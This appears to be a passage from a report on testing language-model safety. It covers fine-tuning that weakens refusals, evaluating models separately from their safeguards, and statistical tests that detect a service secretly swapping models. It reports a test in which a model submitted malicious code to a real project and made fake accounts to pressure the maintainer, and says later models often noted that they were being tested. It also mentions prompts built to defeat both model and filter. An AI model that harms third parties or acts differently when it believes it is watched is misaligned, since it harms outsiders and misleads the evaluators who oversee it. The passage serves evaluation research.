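Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to adapt it to a task. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that this can weaken a model's refusals even when the examples are harmless. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) treats this as an established weakness and adds that general noise in the weights may also damage safety.

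*Q-realign* (2026) links the damage to changes inside the network that make harmful and harmless requests harder to separate. Its method restores some of that separation while quantising the model, a step many developers would take anyway. For a fine-tuned model with 7 billion parameters, this took less than 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Fine-tuning and quantisation have both changed the model since its original safety test, so a developer should test the quantised version as well as the fine-tuned one.

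Retesting only the task that the developer trained for may also be risky. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on computer code and compared its continuations of Wikipedia passages with those of the original model. Their statistical test detected a difference more than half the time after only 42 training steps. The experiment shows that fine-tuning can change a model's output well beyond the subject of the training examples, though it did not measure safety.

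### Safeguards and test set-ups

Users usually reach a language model through a product that adds instructions, filters and tools, and sometimes a second model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model (*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Testing the public product therefore measures both models and the rule that chooses between them. This is the right test for predicting what ordinary users will get, as long as the rule stays the same. It gives little information about how Fable 5 would answer a dangerous request that got past the safeguards, because the weaker model may have produced the harmless answers in the test.

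In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and cyber safeguards off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no harm resulted. The test is strong evidence of what the model can do when no safeguard intervenes. It doesn't show whether the safeguards would have stopped this behavior, or how often it would happen with them on. Finding out would require running the same scenario with the safeguards on.

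In later runs of the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also stated more often that they were being tested. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in a situation that looks less like a test.

Testing a model and its safeguards separately is not enough either. Suppose that, out of 1,000 harmful requests, the model alone would answer 50 and the safeguards would miss 50. If these failures are independent, about two or three requests will get an answer, but if both fail on the same 50 requests, all 50 will. The failures could easily overlap this way when people write prompts to defeat both at once. A shield's proof would cover this case, but a text filter has no such proof.

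The set-up of a test can also affect how capable a model appears. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes results from ARC Prize, which runs the reasoning test ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard set-up and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. The standard score is better for comparing Astra with other companies' models. The adapted score shows that Astra could do better than 70.3%, but users should not expect 100% without the adapted set-up. Similarly, a model that fails at a dangerous task in a standard test may succeed once someone gives it better tools or instructions.

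### Testing which model a service runs

Most people use a language model through a service that returns only text. TAO, the system from the previous section, can detect a substituted model only if the provider publishes fingerprints of its calculations, but statistical tests can detect one from the replies alone.

Gao and colleagues send the same prompts several times to the service and to a trusted copy of the model. They measure the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which both have the same token, and then compute

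D = (average similarity among trusted replies) + (average similarity among the service's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets of replies come from the same model, D, the measured difference between them, should be close to zero. The test estimates how large D can become by chance by repeatedly drawing both sets from the trusted copy. With an average of ten replies to each of 25 prompts, it had a median power (the probability of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% against quantised and watermarked models. In summer 2024 it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models, for less than a dollar each.

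A provider can run the right weights and still fail such a test. It may use a different temperature, a setting that controls how random the replies are, or add instructions of its own. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a test that tolerates such choices while looking for providers that send only some requests to a cheaper model. The tester runs the stated model locally and gives each reply a score:

z = (surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

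The surprise measures how improbable the reply's tokens are under the stated model. The test then chooses the temperature that brings the sum of the scores closest to zero. This largely removes the effect of different settings, which shift most scores together, but a reply from another model may still stand out. Finally, the test counts the replies with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than legitimate settings would normally produce.

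When a substitute model answered a tenth of 200 requests, API-TAIL had a power of at least 69% in 13 of 16 cases. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services classed as honest. Two earlier methods, Gao and colleagues' test and the one from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), had no power when they had to tolerate the same range of settings. But API-TAIL failed badly in one case, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, in the same size. Its power was only 7% even when the substitute answered a quarter of requests.

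Because API-TAIL accepts some lower-precision copies as honest, a service could pass without running the version that the developer tested. A pass is therefore limited evidence of safety, since even an 8-bit copy can answer individual harmful requests differently.

API-TAIL requires the stated model's weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models. Miao, Huang and colleagues instead compare a reseller with the model's official service in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026). They repeatedly ask each service to choose from short lists of items such as numbers or colours, because models differ in which items they favour. With five questions asked 50 times each, more than 99.5% of decisions were correct on the four models they studied most closely. Each check of a reseller cost less than five cents. However, different settings could make the test reject a service running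 the right model. A dishonest reseller might also recognise the questions and send only those to the real model.

Model substitution seems to be a real problem among unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these services used in 187 papers. They tested 24 models from three of these services, and 11 failed an identity check. They treat a failed check as supporting evidence of substitution, not proof. Harmfulness scores ranged from slightly below the official model's to nearly twice as high, so a safety study that relied on these services could have understated or overstated the official model's harmfulness.

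A test of 200 requests cannot rule out occasional substitution. If a service sends one request in 1,000 to another model, there is an 82% chance that none of the 200 will go to that model. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a service may change its model after passing, so anyone who depends on a particular version has to keep repeating the test.
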